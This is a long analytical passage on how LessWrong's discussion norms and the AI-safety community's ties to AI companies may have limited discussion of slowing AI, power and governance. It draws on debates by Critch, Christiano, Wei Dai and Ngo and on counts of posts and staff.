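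Several objections concerned whether anyone could coordinate a slowdown. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard". When he said so to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he conceded the point. Grace likewise complained that colleagues who would attempt an enormous technical problem gave up on a political one at first sight. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning and nuclear power. US regulators, for instance, had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that it would survive a contest in which each side expects the winner to dominate the world. A later EA Forum essay, *On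 restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, strongly favours restraint in principle but treats its feasibility and desirability in practice as the hard questions, especially between countries.

People also held back to protect their friendship with the AI companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and Alexander feared that a hostile campaign would end this and turn AI researchers against safety work. He called the case for breaking the alliance "pretty slim". Grace objected to describing a call for caution as a betrayal, since AI researchers didn't want to die either. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. If the real worry was that companies would retaliate, she wanted people to say so. She added that plenty of people outside the AI safety community had no such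 friendships to protect and could campaign for a slowdown. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from her organisation, AI Impacts, called for more people who care about long-term progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. It also doubted that building AGI was the best route to goals such as curing disease.

Grace suspected that people also had motives they would be less willing to defend, such as hoping that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, not wanting to appear to side with opponents of technology, or feeling uncomfortable about obstructing someone else's project. For many, the phrase "slowing down AI" brought sabotage or terrorism to mind, so they dropped the idea before considering more ordinary options, such as asking companies to agree on when to pause. The politics norm encouraged a similar discomfort with conflict, but people who had never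 read Yudkowsky's essay could feel it too. Dependence on the companies' goodwill would have kept many quiet under any discussion norm.

This silence seems to have reduced research more than MIRI's secrecy did. MIRI's staff kept working on what they didn't publish, whereas Grace described people who answered "of course not" and then stopped thinking about the question. There was some research on the subject, such as the EA Forum essay *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, which examines when people should permanently give up certain forms of AI and whether they could. But at the end of 2022 Grace still had to collect the standard objections herself and test them with simple spreadsheets, which suggests that few people had done even the preliminary work.

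Open discussion of slowing AI didn't necessarily lead to discussion of power. In a LessWrong thread on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter wrote that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical alignment work, because technical progress accumulates more reliably than institution-building. Someone can support delay for that reason without ever asking who should control the AI that eventually arrives.

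### Avoidance in outreach

In April 2025 a LessWrong commenter claimed that people in AI safety were still avoiding that question when speaking to the public. The claim appears under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, which called for more effort on both. The commenter had first argued that LessWrong's members were too blunt for politics, but on reflection decided that "some amount of avoidance may have been inside the house for a long time".

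According to the commenter, outreach focused on topics that could unite people against a common enemy, such as the case for a moratorium on AI development, and neglected what Coherent Extrapolated Volition means and how to make sure the leading developers adopt it. The commenter thought there had originally been good reasons to avoid the subject, partly because the leading research organisations had all seemed to want a future that benefited everyone. The commenter no longer trusted that impression. Outsiders noticed the omission and assumed sinister motives. The commenter disagreed, but suspected that some people at MIRI thought the subject unimportant because they had spent so long near the centre of "an avoidant discourse".

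This is one commenter's impression, and the commenter named no campaign or document to support it. Another participant offered a simpler explanation, that campaigners may leave out the question of whose values an aligned AI should serve because they think nobody can solve alignment in the time left, so the question isn't relevant yet. The first commenter replied that campaigners might hold that belief for political reasons, because it is convenient for anyone seeking a treaty. Rival governments can agree to stop a machine that would kill them all more easily than they can agree on whom it should obey.

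## What researchers say the norms did to their thinking

In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Critch argued that avoiding multi/multi dynamics had become a habit of thought in the rationality community and among effective altruists, who now had trouble thinking about power at all. Such a habit is harder to drop than a deliberate silence, which people can end once they no longer see a reason for it. Christiano, who like Critch knew the community from the inside, disputed much of his argument in the comments, and the two disagreed about what the community was neglecting and why.

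### Critch's account of the blind spot

Critch found it much harder to interest LessWrong's readers in multi/multi dynamics than to interest morally concerned AI researchers with no close ties to the community. More than one reader told him privately that if people who reasoned so carefully weren't interested, the subject probably didn't matter, and the outsiders who cared about it probably reasoned badly. Critch suspected instead that the community's judgement was at fault.

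He had once reacted to the subject the same way. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he tried to tell other students that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They often asked who would decide how safe it should be, or whose values it would serve. These questions almost always drew the conversation away from the danger, so he grew resistant to people who asked them. By 2015 he had begun to think that disagreements among the people with a stake in AI would add to the danger. When he said so to colleagues, their reaction felt like the same "immune response".

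Critch's account is valuable because he describes a change in his own thinking and roughly dates it. But he traces his resistance to arguments with fellow students, not to a forum's rules. Someone who had never heard of the politics norm might have reacted the same way after enough of those arguments.

Critch also suspected a general aversion to politics, and here he did blame Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. He noted, though, that it hadn't asked anyone to be apolitical. Near the start, Yudkowsky warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Readers who doubt their own self-control might therefore avoid the subject and get no practice discussing it clearly. Over time, the culture would select for people who dislike political argument or find it difficult.

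His main evidence was 32 LessWrong posts that cited the essay and had at least 32 karma each. He called this the essay's "LessWrong h-index", after a measure of how often scientists cite a colleague's papers. He also knew at least five people he respected in the community who found it hard to think about topics on which they disagreed with friends or co-workers.

The count shows that the essay was well known, but a post attacking the essay would count as much as one that followed its advice. It also can't show whether any of those authors would otherwise have written about control of AI. The five people described a difficulty with disagreement of any kind, and Critch didn't say whether that difficulty was less common elsewhere. He acknowledged the limits of this evidence and labelled his argument about the essay "observation + speculation".

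In the comments he set out a more detailed mechanism:

1. People are very afraid that others will manipulate them.
2. When they see someone trying to shift the balance of power, they experience it as manipulation and react with fear, disgust or anger.
3. They start to avoid thinking about which actions would be best, and even about how power works.
4. Together with the other influences on the community, this produces a group that ignores power and relies on aligning one AI with one set of wishes.

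Critch thought the same fear also did some good, because people who are afraid of manipulation work harder at reasoning well, which improves their thinking about everything, including power. He therefore wanted members to keep caring as much about rationality while becoming less easily alarmed, and to make room for writing about power among many parties.

Critch named several causes besides politics. One was MIRI's early focus on a single AI serving a single person or group. Another was that people tend to ignore a problem, or even deny that it exists, until a solution looks plausible. MIRI had met this reaction for years when it tried to interest people in alignment, and Critch thought research on cooperation between AI systems was now in the same position. He also acknowledged influences in the other direction, such as Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which he saw as an effort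 to help the community think about interactions among many agents. Critch didn't try to estimate how much the politics norm contributed, which is hard to say with so many causes.

### Christiano's distinction

Christiano's main objection was that Critch had lumped together studying conflict and trying to shift the balance of power. For example, an author who asks why rival AI companies might cut corners on safety is studying how conflict works and how it stops everyone from getting things they all want. An author who campaigns for a particular company to win has decided who ought to have more power and is acting to bring that about. In Christiano's view, the alignment community studied conflict a great deal but traditionally avoided trying to shift the balance of power.

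He supported this by comparing the community with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He thought under 2 per cent of its 2020 proceedings concerned situations with several AI systems. He guessed the figure was 10 to 20 per cent for the rationality and effective altruism communities, and would have been surprised if it were below 10. He counted work on game theory among AIs, on aligning an AI with several people at once, on preventing bargaining from breaking down, and on designs that let one organisation reassure others. He added that these communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment.

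These are the impressions of one well-informed person. Christiano said the comparison was difficult and he wasn't sure of the number, and he didn't list the posts he had in mind. His categories were broad, and most concern AI systems in general rather than the companies and states that might own them, so a critic could accept his figures and still think the community wrote little about who controls AI.

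Christiano agreed that members seldom chose what to do based on how it would shift power. He had explicitly decided not to do so himself, preferring work that would benefit everyone, especially work to prevent catastrophes in which nobody gets what they want. If others had made the same decision, the politics norm may have suited their priorities without creating them.

Christiano argued that most of Critch's causes explained why people might avoid doing politics, but not why they would avoid studying it. LessWrong members often brought up Yudkowsky's essay when someone started arguing about who should have power. Friends and colleagues often disagree about that, so some people may find it hard to think about. Christiano saw the study of conflict as more like any other technical discussion. He accepted that people who dislike an activity may also dislike talking about it, but thought Critch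 hadn't shown that this had happened.

Christiano also had a practical reason for the distinction. In his experience, attempts to settle who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of how conflict works did. He was happy for people to argue about power, but wanted to defend alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment. Critch had encountered the same distraction as a student, and later came to distrust his reaction to it.

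### What they still disagreed about

Critch replied that his argument didn't depend on the distinction. He saw weaknesses in how the community understood power, how it decided what to do about it, and what it then did. He agreed that members thought about these things more than the average AI researcher. But he was comparing them with the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power, because he expected those people to shape the future, and he thought the community mostly disdained their skills. He was criticizing the average LessWrong reader or alignment researcher. He exempted Christiano, who he knew thought about bargaining, and encouraged readers to work for Christiano.

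Both comparisons make their conclusions too easy to reach. Almost any group that discusses the future of AI will think more about conflict than the average machine-learning researcher does, and almost any group of researchers will understand power less well than people who have made a career of winning it. Neither man compared the community with scholars of arms control or company law, who study power without spending their lives seeking it.

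They also left open whether avoiding political action had led people to avoid political thought. The search that found only five mentions of confidence-building measures on LessWrong fits Critch's theory, because people can study such measures without taking sides. Another commenter pointed out that posts about voting theory, an explicitly political subject, were popular on the site, which fits Christiano's view. Introspection won't settle the matter either, because people can't easily report a research question that never occurred to them, even if they remember avoiding an argument.

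Critch conceded that he was more confident that the weakness existed than he was of any explanation for it, so his claim about the effect of the norms is the least certain part of his testimony. He also had a stake in the answer, since he had argued in earlier posts for more work on multi/multi dynamics. Christiano led an alignment research group, so he had a stake in keeping that work separate.

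### Why other researchers chose other subjects

Several commenters on Critch's post explained why they didn't work on power. One thought the world needed to solve two problems: how to give an AI the intended goals, and how a competitive world would use such systems. This commenter worked on goals because they had "nothing intelligent to say" about competition. Another knew power mattered but had specialised in technical alignment and left the rest to others, such as the governance researchers at FHI. A third was keen on research into cooperation and disputed some of Critch's claims, but denied that a general aversion to political thinking explained the disagreement.

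They cited a division of labour and a lack of relevant skill, and none of them mentioned a rule or a fear of moderators. However, members of a forum that discourages political discussion may also have fewer chances to acquire that skill. Another commenter thought the difficulty of the subject was a sufficient explanation, since researchers in most fields prefer simple cases with few parties, but largely shared Critch's impression that the community was biased against politics.

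Another reader liked the argument but objected to the phrase "power dynamics", saying it would "correctly" lead people to dismiss the argument unread. They recommended "bargaining dynamics" because it lends itself to precise models. Someone replied that such models often miss how power works. A leader has power because followers obey, and each follower's willingness to obey depends partly on how powerful the leader already seems. The word "bargaining" suggests that each side is free to refuse, so it doesn't suit questions about power over people who can't.

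Another commenter used a distinction that Scott Alexander popularised. "Mistake theorists" think that political disputes come mainly from errors, which discussion can correct, while "conflict theorists" think that they come from opposed interests. The commenter thought that rationalists and effective altruists leaned strongly towards mistake theory, partly as an emotional defence against the idea that, if power matters, some disputes will end in a fight however well people reason. One reader was surprised by this, because the community's best-known cautionary tale, about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, describes an enormous imbalance of power. But the tale is about a machine's power over people, and someone can fear that without paying attention to power among people.

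### Wei Dai's case against early abstraction

LessWrong members often coped with the politics norm by discussing a political issue in general terms and leaving out the dispute that had prompted it. Two years before Critch's post, Wei Dai's *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* (2019) argued that this made people generalise too soon. Finding the right general description of a problem takes work. If only a few people know the particular case, nobody else can help with that work or notice that the description has left out something important.

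Wei Dai's example was a long dispute in 2009 about whether some comments on LessWrong were offensive. Three veteran members had tried to find the right way to think about the problem before he tried himself. He asked how the community could have made that progress if only a few people had been able to see the comments.

An author who feels strongly about a dispute may argue only for a general principle that favours their side, without mentioning the dispute itself. Readers then can't tell whether the principle fits the case, and the discussion stalls even if the author is right about the dispute. Wei Dai concluded that a norm of discussing politics only in the abstract encourages hidden agendas. He suggested relaxing the norm, with safeguards, and restoring it if things went badly.

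The same problem can arise in writing about AI when LessWrong's frontpage rules lead an author to publish a general theory of why developers race without mentioning the company that prompted it.

One commenter strongly disagreed with relaxing the norm because they wanted to discuss AI safety on LessWrong without seeming to share other members' political opinions. They expected outsiders to make that association, accurately or not. Wei Dai admitted that this might be a "dealbreaker" for many people, perhaps including him. But he thought work on threats to humanity's survival was inherently political and would run into other people's politics as the movement grew. He asked how that could turn out well if the movement's members were still politically naive.

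The commenter suggested discussing politics in person. They thought that moving all AI safety discussion offline would probably slow it down a lot, but that political discussion would lose nothing, because online arguments about politics rarely lead to the truth. They acknowledged that meeting in person would be harder for people outside places like the San Francisco Bay Area. Wei Dai doubted that private conversations could produce enough understanding, or spread it widely enough, to solve the political problems around AI.

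One commenter pointed out that astronomy was a political subject in Rome in 1632 but not in Berkeley in 2019, and doubted that people who could think clearly only about nonpolitical subjects would solve alignment. Another feared that politics "consumes everything valuable" and would bring in powerful outsiders who wanted to control the conversation. This commenter believed LessWrong's poor reputation had helped protect it, because nobody with a political agenda had thought the site worth capturing.

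A participant who agreed with Wei Dai had seen the same problem in disputes among organisations close to the community. In the participant's example, Alice decides that Bob disagrees with her because he doesn't understand some principle, so she writes a long post explaining it. The post is often useful, but the principle usually isn't what they disagreed about. LessWrong's moderators cited the argument in their January 2020 notice about election posts, according to the list of later posts that link to *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*.

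In another LessWrong discussion, a user objected to the way someone had applied an abstract argument to a particular case. The user couldn't explain the objection because they believed the site forbade or strongly discouraged charged political issues, and a general version would be too vague. Someone replied that members could generally discuss politics on their personal blogs. The rule was narrower than the user thought, but the belief had already kept a specific criticism out of the discussion. This is better evidence of a norm limiting thought than the number of posts that cite Yudkowsky's essay, though it is only one case and the dispute may have had nothing to do with AI.

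### Richard Ngo's changing account

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, has written about these problems both as a critic of the community and as someone who contributed to them. While at OpenAI, he argued on the EA Forum that people in AI safety sought power to an unusual degree, for example by raising money, gaining influence in governments and trying to control AI systems' values. He said he had phrased the post abstractly, partly because the topic was sensitive. One reader warned that everyone might agree with the post and assume he meant somebody else, but guessed that specific examples would make it 10 to 50 times harder to write.

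Wei Dai had described this problem, but the forum's rules may not have caused it. An OpenAI employee had obvious reasons to be tactful about who was seeking power over AI, wherever he published.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Ngo (2025) said that the movement had first developed its ideas, then built organisations, and was now affecting national politics. He said it therefore needed people who could study the forces that shape countries over decades. He thought effective altruists were good at imagining AI's long-term future but somehow found the next 20 years of politics less relevant. The text was a Frontpage post on LessWrong and reached 99 karma, so neither the moderators nor the voters hid this call for political thinking from readers. Raemon agreed with much of it but didn't find it especially compelling.

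Ngo's own political ideas got a mixed reception. An EA Forum reader pointed out that population growth explained most of the gap he had shown between American and European economic growth, and a long argument about productivity followed. Ngo later regretted giving the talk. He also wrote that LessWrong didn't feel like a place where he could make progress on politics with other people. He said people there were polite and would grant that a controversial belief might be true, but didn't follow through on what it implied. Several people replied that he had made too many contested claims with too little support, and Ngo conceded that some of his political thinking was sloppy. His difficulty may have had as much to do with his arguments as with a taboo. But one participant in that discussion had thought LessWrong banned politics altogether, years after the moderators had relaxed their approach.

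In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) blamed a different set of norms. Ngo wrote that people in alignment had been extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public, and had felt bound to interpret others charitably and treat disagreements as honest mistakes. As a result, the community gave the heads of AI companies the benefit of the doubt for years, "most notably Sam Altman". Charity is a norm about how to argue, so it can protect powerful people even on a forum that doesn't restrict political subjects.

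Ngo also said that when he reread a post by Adam Shimi, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. The post was one of the few discussions before ChatGPT of the community's failure to criticise AI companies. He thought he had downvoted it because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he was now horrified at how "sycophantic" he had been. Vote totals don't normally show who downvoted a post or why. Others may have had the same fear, and their combined votes could have pushed criticism of the companies down the page.

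Ngo's explanation of an old vote is a reconstruction, offered in an essay arguing that the community had failed. Still, it reflects badly on him, which makes it more credible than a complaint about other people's cowardice. He also wrote that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. According to Manifold, a podcast that interviewed him, he later resigned from its governance team and became an independent researcher. This left him freer to criticise the company, but also gave him a new position to defend.

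In another 2026 account, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that Resolution, an alignment research organisation, offered him a research post and then withdrew it because his public political opinions might make it harder to recruit others. He had told the organisation about a politics course he wanted to run, whose topics included racial differences in IQ and what he called anti-white racism. He argued that taboos on such topics damage AI research. He thought that colonialism was probably the best example of more capable groups taking power from less capable ones, and that discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people were less scared of analysing such struggles honestly. He acknowledged that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already written about the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover.

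One reader found some of Ngo's attitudes "very distasteful", such as his willingness to repost an account that favoured deportations, and thought Resolution was right to worry about his effect on colleagues. Another reader considered some of that account's posts bigoted, though Ngo said he hadn't shared those. The case shows that political statements can affect a researcher's employment. But the dispute was about race and immigration, and Kokotajlo's work suggests that researchers could write about conquest and AI without the same reaction.

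### For and against in 2025 and 2026

Ngo's series on alignment led others to say what they thought had gone wrong. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes from his list of the community's mistakes, which includes sacrificing "clarity in thinking about politics for conformity". Wei Dai gave more weight to a general human weakness at strategy and philosophy. In the replies to the opening post of Ngo's series, also called *What just happened?*, he recalled that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. If he is right, more political discussion might only have produced more bad strategy.

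Another reply questioned whether there had been a mistake, arguing that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to attract some people who wanted to race towards it. Several participants also discussed Open Philanthropy's influence, and one argued that its money had strongly distorted the field. None of these explanations depends on discussion norms, although a norm of charity towards leaders and donors could have made each problem harder to correct.

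*Pragmatisation the way forward*, another response to Ngo, describes technical AI safety as politically naive but rejects his hope of fixing the field by changing its norms. It recommends working with money and power instead. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper had already argued for more attention to institutions. He opened with quotations, including advice to ask how AI "shifts power". The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum as well as his own site, so by 2025 even the most technical of the large forums carried an argument of this kind.

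In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) recalled that people in AI safety had warned of "downside risks" and advised campaigners to focus on current issues. His organisation, ControlAI, instead spoke to British politicians directly about extinction and superintelligence. In little more than a year it briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. These results suggest that the advice was too cautious by then, though ControlAI's approach might have failed ten years earlier, and Alfour has an interest in showing that it works. The advice he rejected was about lobbying, so his account fits Christiano's view that the community avoided political action more than political thought.

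### People who left or stayed away

People who leave a forum seldom write there about why, so most of the testimony comes from those who stayed or remained in close touch. One exception is a former research associate of the Singularity Institute who commented on *What just happened?*. He had joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, but found less of the kind he liked than he had expected. He remembered getting several emails a day about saving the world, for months. He found them overwhelming on top of his job at Google, and left the programme later that year. He added that he would have felt the same if the emails had been about knitting.

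His story complicates the idea that the early community silenced discussion of strategy. There was too much of it inside the institute for at least one mathematician, but outsiders couldn't see any of it. Another participant in the same discussion said that much of their writing in the 2010s had been "parrotting other people", and that they had been more timid then. But their political opinions hadn't changed since 2010. They described a general pressure to conform and didn't attribute it to a rule about politics.

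Others kept their distance because LessWrong seemed too political. A commenter on *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* had stopped mentioning the site in everyday life, largely because of political debates there several years earlier. The commenter had no particular complaint about the debates, but thought they contained too much that a hostile reader could use against anyone associated with the site. A stricter norm against political discussion might have kept this person more involved.

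One newcomer complained that members had met their essays with silence and then downvotes, without offering any counterargument. An established user thought the essays were coherent and probably correct, and suspected that many voters saw politics and reacted against it. This user was guessing at other people's reasons for voting but, unlike the newcomer, was not defending their own essays.

An alignment researcher who wanted LessWrong to ban posts about a controversial book on intelligence said that the site's norm against politics hadn't hurt its discussions. The researcher had earned an invitation to the Alignment Forum by publishing on LessWrong, and so had done well under the norm. An opponent of the ban feared that more censorship would drive away the independent-minded people whom AI safety needed. Another user had committed to the rationality community about a year earlier because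 it tolerated disagreement on subjects that other groups treated as settled.

None of these people described giving up research on AI governance because of the politics norm. A survey might find others who did. The opponent of the ban suggested that LessWrong ask former and occasional members which posts had put them off and whether different rules would bring them back. That proposal was about offensive material, but the same survey could ask political scientists and lawyers whether they had ever wanted to write about AI there, and what had stopped them.

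## What counts of posts and people show

Researchers who remember avoiding a subject can't say how large a gap they left. Counting posts seems more objective, and two LessWrong users tried it in April 2025. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* had complained that the site "still barely addresses" governance and outreach. A site administrator checked a list of posts and counted two to three times as many on governance as the complaint's author did in the same list.

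### One list, two answers

The administrator first guessed that about 15 per cent of LessWrong's submissions concerned governance and outreach, slightly less than the share on technical alignment. The administrator then listed posts with the site's AI tag in a spreadsheet and judged that 34 per cent were clearly relevant to AI governance and another 12 per cent might be. The complaint's author looked at the titles and counted only four posts as relevant and a fifth as possibly relevant.

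| Who counted | Rule for counting a post | Clear cases | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Relevant to AI policy, even if mainly about something else | 34% | 46% |
| Complaint's author | About AI policy, judging by the title | 12% | 15% |

The different rules explain most of the gap. One disputed post was by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news. The complaint's author marked it as a maybe, while the administrator thought it was a clear yes because Mowshowitz's analyses almost always discuss policy. The administrator conceded that most of the other disputed posts were harder to classify. Under the broad rule, a commentary with a few paragraphs about a bill counts as much as a draft treaty. The broad rule is reasonable for measuring whether LessWrong's readers come across governance at all, but the narrow rule is better for measuring whether anyone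 on the site works on it. Neither rule distinguishes posts about power from other governance posts. A post on how a company should document its safety tests would count under both rules, even if it didn't discuss who controls the company.

The sample was also small. The list must have had 32 or 33 posts, because four posts are 12 per cent of 33 and eleven are 34 per cent of 32. If they were a random sample of LessWrong's AI posts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 20 to 50 per cent for the administrator's figure and about 5 to 27 per cent for the author's 12 per cent. Narrowing the administrator's figure to within five percentage points either way would take roughly 345 posts. The five posts the author counted included the complaint itself, and leaving it out lowered the author's range from 12–15 per cent to 9–13 per cent.

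The two read the same posts, so sampling error can't explain why they disagreed, but it does limit what either could conclude about the rest of the site. Recent posts also aren't a random sample, because people write about whatever has just happened. LessWrong's team had just helped publish *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, and a different month might have produced a different mix of posts.

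The author also asked about all posts, including those without the AI tag, and the administrator guessed that 10 to 20 per cent were about governance by the broad rule. If nearly all governance posts carry the AI tag, that guess implies that AI posts made up between 30 and 60 per cent of the site, and the author's narrow rule would then give only 4 to 9 per cent of all posts. Governance's share therefore ranges from 4 to 46 per cent, depending on the rule and on whether it is a share of AI posts or of all posts.

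Later in the discussion, the author explained that the complaint was about what reaches the frontpage. The administrator had classified submissions, so the count didn't measure this. Moderators and voters decide which submissions most visitors see, but nobody in the discussion tested their influence by comparing governance's share of submissions with its share of frontpage posts. A much smaller share of frontpage posts would be good evidence that the site was holding the subject back.

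### Larger samples

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a sample about a hundred times as large, made up of Alignment Forum posts collected in March 2022 and preprints of research papers. A language model converted each item's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs, for posts without an abstract) into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the items into five clusters, and the researchers chose a name for each cluster based on its most prolific authors and most common words.

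Kirchner and colleagues labelled the smallest of their five clusters "AI governance". It had 383 of the 3,201 items, or 12 per cent, while the largest, on the theoretical foundations of alignment, had 988. This is the best available figure for the period before ChatGPT, but it is rough. The researchers had to set the number of clusters themselves, and they acknowledged that choosing five was partly subjective. The figure may also overstate the amount of work on governance. The cluster's most prolific author, with 21 items, was the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, so it probably includes predictions about AI as well as proposals for governing it.

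Other choices probably made governance look smaller. The preprints came mainly from bibliographies of alignment research, and the researchers removed any that weren't about alignment, so a paper on AI and competition law had little chance of getting in. They also left separately published reports out of the clustering, although think tanks often publish in that form. They thought this was unlikely to cause a strong bias because people often announce such reports on the Alignment Forum.

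The governance items tended to be on the Alignment Forum rather than among the preprints. This is only weak evidence against critics who think the forum's membership rules kept the subject out, because the forum supplied about three quarters of the material, and lawyers and political scientists have less reason than computer scientists to post preprints. Christiano's guess of 10 to 20 per cent for the wider community was about situations with several AI systems, so it can't be used to check the 12 per cent figure.

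*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of 497 academic papers on alignment, gives a very different balance. It classes 206 as technical and 291 (59 per cent) as sociotechnical, meaning that they consider AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Because the survey is devoted to sociotechnical work, it may include more of it than a general survey would. The category is also much wider than governance. It would presumably include a paper on whose preferences a chatbot should learn, which is a question of power, even if the paper discussed no law or institution.

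Another group of researchers measured how LessWrong's discussion of AI risk changed after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They took 884 posts with tags for AI risk or alignment from the year before and the year after. They wrote 32 example sentences about "abstract" risks, such as nanobots taking the Earth apart to make paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" ones, such as users tricking ChatGPT into giving harmful answers. Software assigned each post to the set it resembled more. The share of posts in the tangible set rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent, and a shift in the same direction also appeared in a more cautious measure that allowed for doubtful cases.

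This is sometimes relevant to governance, since a law might restrict the release of a model that criminals could misuse. But the software could only classify posts as abstract or tangible, even any about who should control an AI company. The rise therefore shows that members paid more attention to existing systems, but not necessarily to power.

The researchers' check on their own method helps explain the 2025 dispute. Three people independently sorted 40 of the posts, and any two of them agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They had spent weeks or months developing their categories, whereas the administrator and the complaint's author hadn't agreed on a definition before they started.

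### Tags and changing totals

Tags can be too broad for following one subject from year to year. LessWrong's *AI Governance* page defines the subject as how to ensure that society at large benefits from increasingly powerful AI, and includes economics, sociology, law and "many other fields". Posts with the tag include a reading list of policy ideas, lc's argument for obstructing AI companies and an account of talking to congressional staffers. EA Forum's *AI governance* page is also mixed, listing Open Philanthropy's description of its grants and a link to a digital rights group's article about US national security agencies.

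Some of the posts on the EA Forum's page date from 2020 and 2021, so members were writing about governance before ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published yearly totals for either tag, and there is no reliable figure for governance's share before and after 2022. Nobody seems to have counted LessWrong's governance posts from 2009 to 2013 either, when the politics norm was strict and researchers had few other places to publish. A count for those years would be more useful for judging the norm than one for 2025.

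The nearest substitute is one person's download of the EA Forum's posts from September 2014 to June 2023. The share tagged "AI safety" began to rise in about autumn 2021, and by mid-2023 it was higher than any single topic's share had been before. In a follow-up for 2023, "Policy", which isn't limited to AI, was the seventh most common tag on posts but wasn't among the top ten for comments.

Changes in tagging can look like changes in what people write about. The average EA Forum post had 1.6 tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023, so the share of posts with a given tag could rise even if people wrote about the same things. The tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and was then replaced by "AI safety", so anyone who tracked only "AI risk" would think that members had lost interest.

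The total number of posts on LessWrong also grew. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by the site's team, reports that none of the six main tags covered more than 30 per cent of posts in 2021. From April 2022, posts about AI multiplied, while the number on other subjects stayed about the same.

Suppose a forum publishes 100 posts a month, of which 30 are about AI and 6 of those are about governance. AI posts then triple to 90, governance posts double to 12, and non-AI posts stay at 70. Governance has grown from 6 to 7.5 per cent of all posts but fallen from 20 to about 13 per cent of AI posts. Both figures are correct, so the forum's defenders and critics could each cite one in their favour. The share of AI posts is the better measure of whether governance kept up with technical alignment.

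### Counting people

A count of staff avoids some of these problems because it includes governance researchers who never post on a forum. About 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, according to a count from September 2025. These figures are full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. On these figures, the non-technical share rose from 25 to 45 per cent in three years.

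The real increase in the non-technical share may have been much smaller. The version of the list on the EA Forum gives each organisation's founding date. It lists 294 non-technical and 406 technical staff at organisations founded by the end of 2022. If those organisations had been the same size in 2022, the non-technical share would already have been 42 per cent. Either their non-technical teams roughly tripled in three years, or the earlier count missed many people who were already doing this work. The list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute (founded in 2018) and the AI Now Institute (founded in 2017), which study AI's effects on society and developed largely outside the forums. Whether the field was neglecting governance in 2022 depends partly on whether the field includes such groups.

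The individual figures are also uncertain. The author looked at each organisation's website, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, said it had about 18 people, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out Chinese groups. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought its figure of 25 was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

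"Non-technical" also covers more than governance research. In the EA Forum version, 223 of the 489 non-technical staff work at organisations labelled "governance", and 50 of those 223 work at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law. The other non-technical staff include forecasters and protest organisers. A narrower measure, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the 300 may have been doing the same work earlier under another name.

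Even with large errors, the staff count makes it hard to argue that AI safety as a whole was ignoring governance by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the years when the forums had most influence, because the 2025 list uses each organisation's current staff number for its whole history, which makes the early figures too high. One reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. The count's author, who had estimated about 50, agreed that this was too high.

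### Why posts are a poor measure of research

If nearly half the field's staff were non-technical in 2025 but, by the narrow rule, only about one in eight AI posts on LessWrong was about governance, then governance specialists were probably posting there less than alignment researchers were. Participants in the April 2025 discussion gave several reasons. One noticed that some policy writers had their own newsletters and didn't copy them to LessWrong. Another pointed to *AI 2027* and to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to AGI, and thought both had more impact as separate websites than they would have had as LessWrong posts. A friend of the complaint's author suggested that many of the most capable people had already moved into governance and outreach, where standing on the forum did little to help them.

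These explanations make a low number of posts weaker evidence that little research was done. The forum may still have been at fault, since specialists may have gone elsewhere because they felt unwelcome. One participant thought that policy people would be reluctant to comment on LessWrong because its style didn't suit them and hostile outsiders could use their association with it against them. They preferred a separate policy forum. Someone replied that policy might then lose touch with the technology it was meant to regulate.

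A lawyer in the same discussion had seen that happen at a meeting of a European institution that was drafting a code of practice for AI companies. She asked about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and most of the experts there had never heard of it. She also thought most LessWrong members didn't know that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent". Counting posts or staff would not reveal this problem, because both groups could be large and still not read each other's work.

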